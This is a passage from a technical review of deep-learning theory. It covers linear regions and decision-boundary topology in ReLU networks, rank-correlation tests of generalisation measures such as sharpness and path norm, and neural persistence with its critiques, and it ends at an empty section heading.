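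"Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns" (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) counts activation regions, the parts of the input space within which no neuron switches on or off. A network has at least as many activation regions as linear regions, and usually about the same number. With N neurons and d inputs, the expected total is about N^d/d!. The paper's theorem limits the average number per unit of volume to (TN)^d/d! when N is at least d. The constant T depends on how steeply the neurons' weighted sums change with the input and how tightly their biases cluster. Depth hardly affects T as long as the layers are much wider than the network is deep.

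Along a line through the input space, a new region starts wherever some neuron's sum crosses zero. For one neuron to create many regions, its sum has to rise and fall repeatedly, and its bias has to be set so that every swing crosses zero. With random weights of the usual size, the sum crosses zero only about once per unit of length, whichever layer the neuron is in, so each neuron adds a few regions but does not multiply the existing ones.

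The folding constructions avoid this limit by using large, carefully coordinated weights. For example, a network with 3n + 4 neurons can compute a zigzag with 2ⁿ teeth. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a network, and most of the teeth disappeared.

Training could find coordinated weights, so they also counted regions during training on MNIST, along lines through the origin and a training image. Each network started with about as many regions along a line as it had neurons. The number fell slightly early in training, then rose, but stayed close to its starting value throughout. The trained networks reached test accuracies of 95–98%.

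Because MNIST is easy, another experiment used a task that rewards having many regions. A network with three layers of 32 neurons had to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The number of regions rose during training, and rose more when there were more points to memorise, but never by more than a small constant factor. With the most points, training failed.

The theorem does not guarantee these results, because training could make T large. It is also much weaker for images. A network with 96 neurons and 784 inputs has fewer neurons than inputs, so the theorem allows 2⁹⁶ regions per unit of volume, which is no better than the trivial limit. The small counts for MNIST apply only to lines and planes through the space of images, not to the whole space. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), Tseran and Montúfar found similar averages in 2021 for maxout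 networks, whose neurons output the largest of several sums.

### Exact decision boundaries of random networks

A network with thousands of linear regions can still have a decision boundary in one piece. Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, computed the boundary's Betti numbers exactly instead of estimating them from sample points. The algorithm locates the corners of the linear regions, where the number of neurons switching on or off equals the number of inputs. At each corner, it records whether each neuron's weighted sum is positive, negative or zero. Masden proved that, for almost all weights, these records determine how all the regions and their faces fit together, and therefore the topology of the boundary.

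Masden generated 50 random networks for each architecture, with two to four inputs and one or two hidden layers. The table gives the average number of separate components of the boundary.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Unbounded components | Bounded components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 15, 15 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 10, 10 | 1.38 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
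| 4 | 15 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 5, 5 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 8, 8 | 1.84 | 0.04 |

The networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of fifteen neurons had one boundary curve on average, although a network with two hidden layers of eight can have a boundary with 18 pieces. Networks with one hidden layer never had more than three unbounded components, but a network with two hidden layers and four inputs had twelve.

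Masden concluded that depth matters more than width, and that extra width adds complexity only in networks with more than one hidden layer. The evidence is weak. Depth made no difference with two inputs, and the clearest increase, from 0.82 to 1.84 with four inputs, has a standard error of 0.3. The networks were also tiny and untrained. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so for images the method works only on low-dimensional slices.

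### How the shape of the data changes from layer to layer

Naitzat and colleagues measured the shape of the data in trained networks instead of the shape of the decision region. Each layer turns the points of a class into a new set of points, the activations, and the researchers estimated the Betti numbers of this set after every layer.

They used three artificial datasets:

- nine disks that sit in the nine holes of a surrounding region;
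- nine pairs of solid rings, linked like a chain;
- nine nested groups, each with a ball inside a sphere inside a larger sphere.

The networks had four to ten layers, mostly with 15 neurons each, and used ReLU, tanh or leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.2 where ReLU sets them to zero. For each combination, Naitzat and colleagues trained at least 30 networks that fitted every training point and misclassified about 0.01% of new ones.

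Layers stretch some parts of the data and shrink others, so distances in different layers aren't comparable. To correct for this, they linked each point to its k nearest neighbours and defined the distance between two points as the number of links on the shortest path between them. They knew the true Betti numbers of the original data, so they chose a k and a scale that reproduced those numbers and used both for every layer.

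The Betti numbers of each class nearly always fell to those of a solid ball by the last layer. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, which occasionally raised them for a few layers. The loops of the linked rings lasted the longest. In shallower networks, most of the change happened in the last few layers.

ReLU can simplify a shape because it sends many points to the same point. For example, a layer can shift a complicated part of the data until all its coordinates are negative, and ReLU collapses that part to a single point. Tanh never sends two different numbers to the same number, so Naitzat and colleagues attribute its simplifying effect to rounding, which turns values very close to 1 into exactly 1. Rounding is probably not the whole explanation. The last layer of these networks goes from 15 dimensions to two, which can merge points with any activation function, and the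 estimate counts two pieces as one if a layer moves them close enough together.

They found the same pattern on MNIST, with a ten-layer network that separated one digit from the other nine. The table gives the sum of the first three Betti numbers for the images of the digit 0 at the finest of their three scales.

| Activation function | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
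| Tanh | 525 | 356 | 145 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 182 | 16 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 106 | 6 | 1 |

The result depends strongly on the scale. The sum for the input is 6 instead of 525 at the middle scale, and 1 at the coarsest, where there is nothing to simplify.

Some simplification is also almost inevitable. A network that confidently separates two classes has to output nearly the same value for all points of a class, so each class ends up as one tight cluster. The same should hold for the training points of a network that has memorised random labels. The informative part of the result is therefore how the simplification proceeds through the middle layers. Naitzat and colleagues kept only accurate networks, so they could not compare this with test error.

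### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Paluzo-Hidalgo (2025), in *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons*, reports that Suresh and colleagues also found Betti numbers falling with depth. Paluzo-Hidalgo's own method follows individual pieces and holes from one layer to the next, so it can show which merge and which survive. On artificial and medical data, it identified layers that seem redundant.

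*Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) tests whether the pattern extends beyond ordinary feedforward networks. Predictive coding networks can also run backwards to reconstruct an input from a class label, so one might expect them to preserve the shape of the data through more layers. The paper measures when simplification happens by the average layer at which pieces disappear, weighting each layer by the number of pieces lost there. For example, if nine pieces become four in layer 2 and one in layer 5, the average is (2 × 5 + 5 × 3)/8 ≈ 3.1.

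On the nine disks, the pieces again merged as the data passed through the network, on average 3.6 layers later than in feedforward networks with the same layer sizes and activation function. Smaller networks merged the pieces earlier, with rank correlations between size and timing of 0.72 to 0.79. Networks that merged them later tended to reconstruct inputs better (the correlation between timing and reconstruction error was −0.58). On MNIST, the three architectures tested showed similar trends, at scales chosen because finer and coarser ones showed little.

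The two types of network had the same accuracy, so simplification can happen several layers earlier or later with no difference in test error.

### Choosing a model by its boundary

Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2018), in *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, directly compared the complexity of decision boundaries with accuracy. They imagined a customer who has to pick one of a vendor's trained classifiers without being able to test them all. They measured complexity by estimating the boundary from labelled points, counting its pieces and holes at each scale, and adding up the counts. They used the true labels to measure a dataset and the predicted labels to measure a classifier.

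MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 were each divided into 45 datasets, one for each pair of classes, and a convolutional network was trained on each. The dataset of handwritten 0s and 4s has complexity 479. The classifier trained on 0s and 9s has a similar complexity, 525, and classified 96.08% of the 0s and 4s correctly. The classifier trained on 0s and 5s has complexity 1,058 and classified only 63.41% correctly. However, handwritten 4s look much more like 9s than like 5s, which could explain the difference in accuracy without any topology.

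A broader test compared the five classifiers closest in complexity to each dataset with the five farthest from it. The closest ones were more accurate on average in all three collections. But among classifiers simpler than the data, a closer match did not improve accuracy on MNIST, and the simplest classifiers did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. So the advantage came from avoiding classifiers with a more complicated boundary than the data needed. Those classifiers come from pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, and this difficulty, rather than the boundary's shape, may explain the effect.

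### Penalising extra pieces of the boundary

Correlations like these cannot show that a simpler boundary causes better accuracy. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2018) provided stronger evidence in *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology* by changing the boundary's topology during training.

We can picture the classifier's output as the height of a landscape with the sea at level zero, so that the decision boundary is the shoreline. In their example, the boundary has three components: one long U-shaped coast and the shores of two lakes. The left lake can be removed by filling it, which raises its bed by 0.55, or by digging a channel to the sea through the lowest point of the land between them, which lowers that land by 0.21. A lake's robustness is the smaller of these two changes, which is 0.21 for the left lake and 0.83 for the right.

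The penalty is the sum of the squared robustness values of all components except the most robust one, which here is the coast:

0.21² + 0.83² ≈ 0.73.

Training then minimises the usual loss plus λ times this penalty, with the weight λ chosen by cross-validation. For the left lake, each training step lowers the land at the lowest crossing point until the channel opens. Because of the squares, the penalty pulls about four times harder on the right lake than on the left, so the right lake can remain only if enough training examples support it.

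Chen and colleagues tested the penalty on kernel logistic regression, which classifies a point by its weighted similarity to the training examples, not on neural networks. The table compares the classifier's test error, in per cent, under this penalty and under standard penalties on the size of the weights. The averages are recomputed from the paper's figures for individual datasets, because two of its printed averages don't match those figures and exaggerate the gain.

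| Data | Standard penalties | Topological penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Six artificial datasets | 17.16 | 16.92 |
| Six small public datasets | 13.94 | 12.64 |
| The same without the molecular data | 12.90 | 12.64 |
| Kidney cancer | 31.38 | 26.81 |
| Brain scans | 34.07 | 33.24 |

The topological penalty lowered the error on 11 of the 14 datasets, left it unchanged on two and raised it on one. Most of the reductions were less than one percentage point. The two large ones were on the molecular data, where the error fell from 19.10% to 12.62%, and the kidney cancer data. These datasets have only 106 and 243 examples, so the improvements amount to about seven and eleven fewer errors.

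Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps most when labels are noisy. That is true compared with two methods that penalise the boundary's geometry, whose errors rose to about 30% when 20% of the training labels were perturbed. But the gain over standard penalties was 0.2 points with no noise and 0.1 points with 20% noise.

With more than two inputs, the method computes the penalty from a graph linking each training example to its three nearest neighbours, so the penalty does not measure the boundary far from the data. The gradient for each component also depends on the output at a single point. Carrière, Ike and colleagues (2026) explain in *Persistence-based topological optimization* that early methods for optimising such quantities lacked theoretical guarantees and behaved erratically in experiments. Several newer methods address these problems.

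### Complexity and test error

Hanin and Rolnick come closest to comparing linear regions directly with test error. They tracked the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary during training on MNIST, and it stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N for a network with N neurons. As test accuracy improved, the regions first grew and then shrank, so regions of the same size can occur at both low and high accuracy. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that a network learns simple patterns first and later fits individual examples, but say they do not fully understand the result.

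They also trained a 96-neuron network on MNIST with some of the labels replaced by random ones. The number of regions along a line stayed near 96 and rose only slightly as the network memorised more labels. A measure that predicts generalisation should rise here, since memorising random labels does not help on new images. But the rise was tiny compared with the effect of random labels on the generalisation gap in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

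The number of regions probably ranks architectures wrongly by test error. It depends mainly on the number of neurons, so wider networks have more regions. In Bona-Pellissier and colleagues' experiments, wider networks had lower test error. If the number of regions also grew with width in those networks, the networks with the most regions had the lowest error, and counting regions would fail in the same way as functional dimension did.

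## How is a predictor of generalisation tested?

Researchers make four different claims about measures such as functional dimension, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others:

- *The measure gives a bound that holds.* Proof settles this. The VC bound holds for networks of any size.
- *The bound is numerically useful.* The VC bound fails here, because it is vacuous for large networks.
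- *The measure ranks networks correctly.* A vacuous bound can still do this if it is larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap.
- *The measure causes good generalisation.* If we could change the measure and nothing else, the gap would change too.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) shows how a valid bound on error can fail to identify a cause of low error. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. One valid bound on its error is proportional to the length of its weight vector. If we multiply the weights by ten after training, the bound becomes ten times larger, but the classifier labels every point as before, so its error stays the same. The length reflects how the data and the training rule interacted, and does not itself make the error low.

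Testing a network on held-out data gives an accurate estimate of its error, but does not explain that error or help to predict the error of another network.

### A grid of 2,187 networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard test of the third claim, and to some extent the fourth, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and varied seven settings: batch size (the number of examples per training step), learning rate (the size of the steps), dropout, weight decay, optimiser, depth and width. Three values for each setting gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They compared about 40 measures on these networks.

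Each network was trained until its loss reached 0.01. Otherwise some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

Kendall's rank correlation τ compares every pair of networks. A pair counts as right if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and as wrong if it has the smaller gap. Then

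τ = (right pairs − wrong pairs) / all pairs.

It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for guessing and −1 for a reversed ranking.

### When the learning rate drives both

An invented example shows how τ can mislead. Twelve networks are trained, one for each combination of three learning rates and four batch sizes. The generalisation gap grows when the learning rate falls or the batch size rises. The measure depends on the learning rate, and its remaining variation is unrelated to the gap.

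| Learning rate | Gap in points, for batch sizes 16, 32, 64, 128 | Measure, for the same batch sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.1, 1.3 |
| 0.03 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 2.2, 2.4, 2.1, 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 15, 16, 17, 18 | 3.2, 3.4, 3.1, 3.3 |

The learning rates differ in 48 of the 66 pairs, and the measure ranks all of these correctly. In the other 18 pairs the learning rates are equal, and the measure ranks nine correctly and nine wrongly. So τ = (57 − 9)/66 ≈ 0.73, although the measure gives no information beyond the learning rate.

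The granulated Kendall coefficient is computed by varying one setting at a time and averaging the results. Comparing the three learning rates at any fixed batch size gives τ = 1, and comparing the four batch sizes at any fixed learning rate gives τ = 0. The average is 0.5, which is lower than the ordinary τ but still makes the measure look better than it is. The correction is stronger when more settings vary, because the learning rate is then only one of many. In Jiang and colleagues' grid, a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have τ = 0.362 but a granulated coefficient of 0.11.

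Conditional mutual information handles the example better. For each pair of networks, we ask which has the larger measure and which has the larger gap. We then calculate how much knowing the first answer reduces our uncertainty about the second when we already know certain settings, and divide by that uncertainty to get a number between 0 and 1. In the example, the number is 0 once we know the learning rate. Jiang and colleagues calculated it for every choice of up to two known settings and used the smallest value as the score.

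A score of zero suggests that the settings explain the correlation. A positive score does not prove that the measure causes the gap, because a combination of three or more settings could still drive both. The score also ignores direction, so a measure that ranks every pair in reverse gets the same score as one that ranks every pair correctly.

### How the measures did in 2019

The margin is the difference between the score of the correct class and the highest other score, taken at the tenth percentile of the training examples. Larger margins should mean smaller generalisation gaps, so the table uses the inverse. The spectral bound multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root, so rescaling a neuron does not change it. Sharpness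 here is the inverse of the largest relative change to the weights that keeps the training error at or below 10% even in the worst direction.

| Measure | τ | Granulated coefficient | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension bound | −0.251 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.005 |
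| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |

The last row, included for comparison, ranks networks by their true generalisation gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

The VC bound and the number of parameters change only with depth and width. Deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps, so both measures have a rank correlation of −0.909 with the gap when depth varies. The spectral bound is also negatively correlated with the gap, and most of its information comes from the network's depth. More dropout usually reduced the gap but made the weights larger, so the norms tended to predict its effect in the wrong direction.

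Sharpness did best, with a positive correlation for all seven settings, but its τ of 0.484 means that it ranked only about 74% of pairs correctly.

### The worst case instead of the average

Dziugaite and colleagues objected that an average can hide complete failures, and that a theory should hold under all the conditions it claims to cover. They compared 24 measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Each test changed one setting, such as the number of layers from two to three, and used ten random starts at each value. They recorded how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap, leaving out changes too small to distinguish from noise.

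Each measure was wrong every time for at least one change of setting. Most measures predicted that more training data reduces the gap, but some bounds based on weight norms grew with the amount of data. Norms did best when the learning rate changed. The effect of depth was hard to predict with any of the measures. Width had so little effect on the gap that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

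Judging a measure by one failure among so many comparisons is harsh, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat this criterion as a way to find out where a measure works. On SVHN alone, some measures were quite reliable for about 90% of the changes.

### The 2020 competition

Jiang and several of these researchers then organised a public contest, described in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020). Entrants wrote a program that received a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger gap. The program ran on the organisers' computers, with no access to the optimiser, the test data or the internet.

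The contest had eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 with no task 3. Each task was a family of networks trained on one dataset with different settings. Entrants could download tasks 1 and 2, tasks 4 and 5 were used for a public leaderboard, and tasks 6 to 9 decided the winners. The organisers took each entry's smallest conditional mutual information on each task, then averaged these values over the tasks to get its score. They supplied the VC dimension as a weak baseline and the true generalisation gap with added noise as a strong one. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) reports a total of 550 networks and six image datasets across the tasks.

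The winning method, from *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), uses the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of activations within each class with the distance between classes. A low value means tight, well-separated clusters. Among networks with different architectures, the index worked best on the first layer.

*Input margins can predict generalization too* describes a later method that predicts the gap very well by generating artificial test images and measuring the network's accuracy on them. The method does not explain the gap, because it does not connect the gap to any property of the network.

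### Limits on every measure

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proved that no formula can give the error of every large network from its weights and training data. The result covers, for example, a network that can label d points in every possible way and is trained on n = d/2 of them.

1. The training labels say nothing about the other d/2 points, because every labelling of those points is possible.
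2. One training algorithm always outputs a particular function h whenever h fits the data. If h is the truth, its error is 0.
3. Another algorithm picks at random among all the functions that fit, and happens to pick h. On average, it gets half of the unseen points wrong, which gives an error of about 1/4 over all d points.
4. The formula receives the same h and the same training data in both cases, so it must give the same answer. Whatever the answer is, it is wrong by at least about 1/8 in one of them.

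The theorem shows that this happens for about half of the combinations of algorithm and data source, not just in one unusual example.

This argument does not apply to a formula that also takes the training algorithm into account, but a second theorem limits such formulas. When there is too little data to learn every function in a class, an algorithm that learns some of them well cannot have an error estimate that is accurate for every data source. This theorem should also cover measures of the training path, since the algorithm, its random choices and the data determine the path.

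These results concern estimates that must be accurate for all data sources. They leave open whether a measure can work for ordinary training on photographs, and they do not directly address ranking. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider accuracy in all cases unimportant, and recommend stating, with every new bound, which data or algorithms it is meant for.

### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

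Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested whether measures stay stable when a change in training barely affects the error. The path norm, one of the better measures in 2019, was not stable. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on FashionMNIST in three ways that gave similar test error. With one optimiser (SGD with momentum), the path norm started at about 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With another (Adam) at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and did not fall steadily. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it was above 100,000 again.

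A measure from PAC-Bayes theory was more stable, but gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. Zhang and Louis did better with a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data. It was close to the true error and ranked the three datasets correctly. However, it does not depend on the optimiser or learning rate, so it cannot explain differences caused by them.

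The most favourable recent results come from Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*. They suspected that earlier studies had lost information by merging sharpness and complexity into a single number. They kept the two separate and looked only at pairs in which one network is lower on both. The contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which that network still has the larger generalisation gap, and guessing would give a rate of 50%.

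Sharpness worked much better when measured with large random changes to the weights instead of tiny ones. For a ResNet18 without batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations inside the network), switching to large changes cut the contradiction rate of sharpness combined with the weight norm from 49.5% to 3.4%. The choice of complexity measure mattered most when different kinds of network were pooled, and there the function norm (the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs) worked much better than the weight norm. The table shows contradiction rates in per cent, with sharpness measured by large changes.

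| Networks | With weight norm | With function norm |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Vision transformer | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 40.0 | 31.3 |
| Several architectures pooled | 29.9 | 2.1 |
| Several architectures and optimisers pooled | 27.0 | 6.6 |

This pair is probably the best current predictor that uses no topology, although it fails for one of the architectures and nobody knows why. The test is easier than Jiang and colleagues' in two ways. It skips the pairs of networks where sharpness and complexity disagree, and it does not hold the learning rate and other settings fixed, so the confounding in the invented example could occur here too. Cheng and colleagues define the gap by the loss rather than the error rate. A wrong answer adds more to the loss when the network's outputs are large, which may account for some of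 the function norm's success.

### The baselines for topological measures

The weight norm takes almost no computation, unlike sharpness and the function norm, and the ratio of learning rate to batch size is known before training starts. In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) compared measures of the training path with the weight norm and this ratio. They trained each architecture on a grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes.

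For image classification, the two baselines were very hard to beat. The weight norm had a τ of −0.88 for a seven-layer network on MNIST and −0.91 for AlexNet, an older image network, on CIFAR-10. The ratio had a τ of −0.90 in the first case and −0.91 in the second. Networks with a larger weight norm or a larger ratio therefore tended to have smaller gaps. When a seven-layer network predicted house prices, the weight norm's τ reversed sign to +0.72 and the ratio's was only 0.10.

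The baselines are so strong partly because only the learning rate and batch size varied. In Jiang and colleagues' grid, which varied seven hyperparameters, the weight norm had a τ of 0.073. A topological measure that does well when only the learning rate and batch size vary may just be a compute-heavy way of recovering the learning rate. A good measure should rank networks better than both baselines, with the direction of the prediction fixed beforehand. It should also rank them correctly when they share a learning rate and batch size, and when depth and width vary.

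## Do weights and activations reveal a network's test error?

The weight norm depends on the size of the weights but not on which neurons they connect. Since 2018, researchers have tried to extract more information from a trained network by treating its neurons as points and applying persistent homology to them. Some measures use only the weights, and others use the activations. None needs a test set, so if one revealed the test error, people with few labelled examples could use all their examples for training.

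### Neural persistence

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, look at one weight matrix at a time. The neurons on both sides of the matrix are points, and each weight is a connection between two of them. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every weight in the network and divide it by the largest one, so that all the scaled weights lie between 0 and 1.
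2. Start with the neurons of one layer and no connections, so that every neuron is a separate piece. Then add the connections one by one, from the strongest to the weakest.
3. Whenever a connection joins two pieces, record 1 minus its scaled weight. If the two neurons already belong to the same piece, record nothing.
4. Record a 1 for the single piece that is left at the end. Square all the recorded numbers, add them up and take the square root.
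5. Divide by √(n − 1), where n is the number of neurons in the layer. This is the largest possible value, so the result lies between 0 and 1.
6. Average the results over all layers.

For example, take a layer with two inputs and two outputs that contains the network's largest weight, 2.0.

| Connection | Weight | Scaled weight | What happens | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | the two neurons join | 0 |
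| Input 1 to output 2 | −1.6 | 0.8 | output 2 joins them | 0.2 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | input 2 joins them | 0.5 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | already in one piece | nothing |

The sum of squares is 1 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.25 = 1.29, and its square root is 1.14. Dividing by √3 gives a neural persistence of 0.66. Neural persistence would be 0.58 if the three weaker connections all had a scaled weight of 0.9, and 0.93 if they all had 0.1. It is therefore high when a few connections are much stronger than the rest.

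The calculation is fast, because most of the work is sorting the weights. It tracks only pieces and ignores holes.

Rescaling a ReLU neuron can change neural persistence, although it leaves the network's function unchanged. If output 1 is a hidden ReLU neuron and we double its incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, the largest weight in this layer becomes 4.0 and the scaled weights become 1, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.2. The layer's neural persistence then rises from 0.66 to 0.80. Rescaling can change the weight norm too. Neither measure can therefore determine the test error by itself, although both could correlate with it among networks trained in similar ways.

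### Dropout, batch normalisation and early stopping

Rieck and colleagues first showed that neural persistence separates trained networks from failed ones. They trained networks without hidden layers on MNIST. The networks that reached about 91% accuracy had clearly different neural persistence from those whose training they had sabotaged, which reached only 38–65%.

They then trained a network with two hidden layers of 650 neurons on MNIST, 50 times each with dropout, with batch normalisation and with neither. Both techniques raised neural persistence, dropout more than batch normalisation, and test accuracy followed the same pattern.

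Their main application was early stopping. Networks can overfit if they train for too long, so people usually hold back some labelled data, called a validation set, and stop training when the loss on it no longer improves. Rieck and colleagues instead stopped when neural persistence had not risen for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training data). On Fashion-MNIST, averaged over 625 combinations of this waiting time and the epoch at which monitoring began, their rule stopped training half an epoch earlier than the validation-loss rule, and test accuracy was 0.08 percentage points lower.

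The rule was less reliable elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, it gave almost 10 points more accuracy than the validation loss for some combinations, but for others it trained up to 15 epochs longer, out of a maximum of 80. A convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST reached 91.73% accuracy with full training. Stopping training based on the neural persistence of a convolutional layer lowered accuracy by up to 4 points and never improved it.

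Early stopping based on neural persistence has an advantage when many labels are wrong. When most of the training and validation labels were replaced with random ones, early stopping based on validation loss ended training very late or not at all, and the network overfitted. Neural persistence does not depend on validation labels, and its stopping time stayed stable.

Neural persistence predicted accuracy badly, though a good stopping rule only has to detect when training has settled. Rieck and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons on Fashion-MNIST. Some started from the usual random weights, with a neural persistence of about 0.38, and others from weights chosen to give about 0.90. Both groups reached similar accuracies. Among the networks that ended with a neural persistence between 0.90 and 0.95, validation accuracy ranged from 9.8%, which is no better than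 guessing, to 86.3%. Rieck and colleagues found no correlation between neural persistence and accuracy in these deeper networks.

### Neural persistence and the variance of the weights

In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) found that neural persistence depends mainly on how widely the weights vary and whether the strong weights are concentrated on particular neurons.

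A layer with three inputs and two outputs shows the effect of concentration. Suppose its scaled weights are 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If both weak weights belong to the same input, that input can join the others only through a weak connection, and neural persistence is 0.68. If the same weights are arranged so that the two weak ones belong to different inputs, every neuron joins through a strong connection, and neural persistence is 0.51.

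Girrbach and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by shuffling the weights within each matrix, which keeps the variance but destroys any concentration. They trained 1,440 networks with two to four weight matrices on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. In the matrices after the first, shuffling mostly changed neural persistence by less than 0.02, about as much as starting from different random weights does. The change was not statistically significant in any of these later matrices, but it was in the first matrix for 60 of the 72 combinations of architecture and dataset, probably because some pixels matter more than others. Shuffling also changed neural persistence a lot in networks with no hidden layer, which have only this matrix.

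In later layers, neural persistence hardly depends on which neurons are connected. A neuron in a wide layer has hundreds of connections and usually joins the others through its strongest one. If weights don't differ systematically between neurons, the weight of that connection is the largest of several hundred numbers from the same distribution. If the scaled weights have low variance, most are tiny compared with the largest weight in the network, so the neurons join late and neural persistence is high.

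For each combination of architecture and dataset, Girrbach and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the neural persistence of 20 networks from the logarithm of the variance of their weights. The lines explained between 93% and 99.9% of the variation in neural persistence.

The variance takes much less computation than neural persistence and did as well in the applications. When it was used as a stopping rule, training ran 1.3 to 2.3 epochs longer on average than with neural persistence, and test accuracy was very slightly higher, by at most 0.02 points. On MNIST, it was equally good at distinguishing networks trained with dropout or batch normalisation from those trained without. Neither measure could do this on Fashion-MNIST, so the agreement between neural persistence and good practice that Rieck and colleagues reported may be specific to MNIST. Girrbach and colleagues also failed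 to reproduce the original early-stopping results, even after using the original code and asking its authors for advice. They suspect that the networks were trained with different settings.

Neural persistence is divided by √(n − 1) to make layers of different sizes comparable, but when Girrbach and colleagues drew random weights from one fixed distribution, larger matrices still had lower normalised values. A wider network can therefore have a lower neural persistence just because it is wider.

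### Deep graph persistence

Averaging over layers also ignores how the layers work together. A neuron may have a strong incoming connection but only weak outgoing ones, so that little of its signal reaches the output. Girrbach and colleagues' replacement, deep graph persistence, follows connections through the whole network:

1. In each layer, subtract the mean weight and divide by the standard deviation, so that differences in variance between layers disappear. Then take absolute values and divide by the largest one in the network.
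2. Give each path from an input to an output the strength of its weakest connection.
3. For each pair of an input and an output, keep the strength of the strongest path between them.
4. Treat these strengths as the weights of a single layer and compute its neural persistence.

For example, suppose two paths lead from an input to an output. One has connections of strength 0.9 and 0.2, so its strength is 0.2, the weaker of the two. The other has connections of 0.5 and 0.6, so its strength is 0.5. We keep the larger value, 0.5. For a network that classifies MNIST images, the result is always a 784 by 10 table, regardless of the number and width of the hidden layers.

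Unlike neural persistence, deep graph persistence did not follow the variance of the weights. But it was no better as a stopping rule, with average test accuracies within 0.01 points of those from neural persistence on all three datasets. Girrbach and colleagues concluded that it remains unclear whether the weights alone are enough to judge generalisation.

They had more success detecting corrupted images. They multiplied each weight by the activation entering it, so that every image gives its own values, then used a statistical test to compare a batch of images with clean ones. The table shows the percentage of the time that each method detected random noise in batches of 100 images, where between a quarter and three quarters of the images were noisy.

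| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 18.9 | 43.1 | 65.0 |
| Neural persistence with activations | 31.3 | 16.1 | 37.2 |
| Last layer's weights times activations | 38.5 | 32.8 | 51.3 |
| Deep graph persistence with activations | 50.9 | 40.7 | 79.2 |

Much of the improvement over neural persistence came from standardising the layers, which alone raised its detection rate on MNIST from 37.2% to 75.1%. Following paths without standardising gave 67.7%. Deep graph persistence was worse than the other methods at detecting rotated or enlarged images. Detecting unusual inputs is useful, but it does not predict a network's error on ordinary test images.

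### Graphs of correlated neurons

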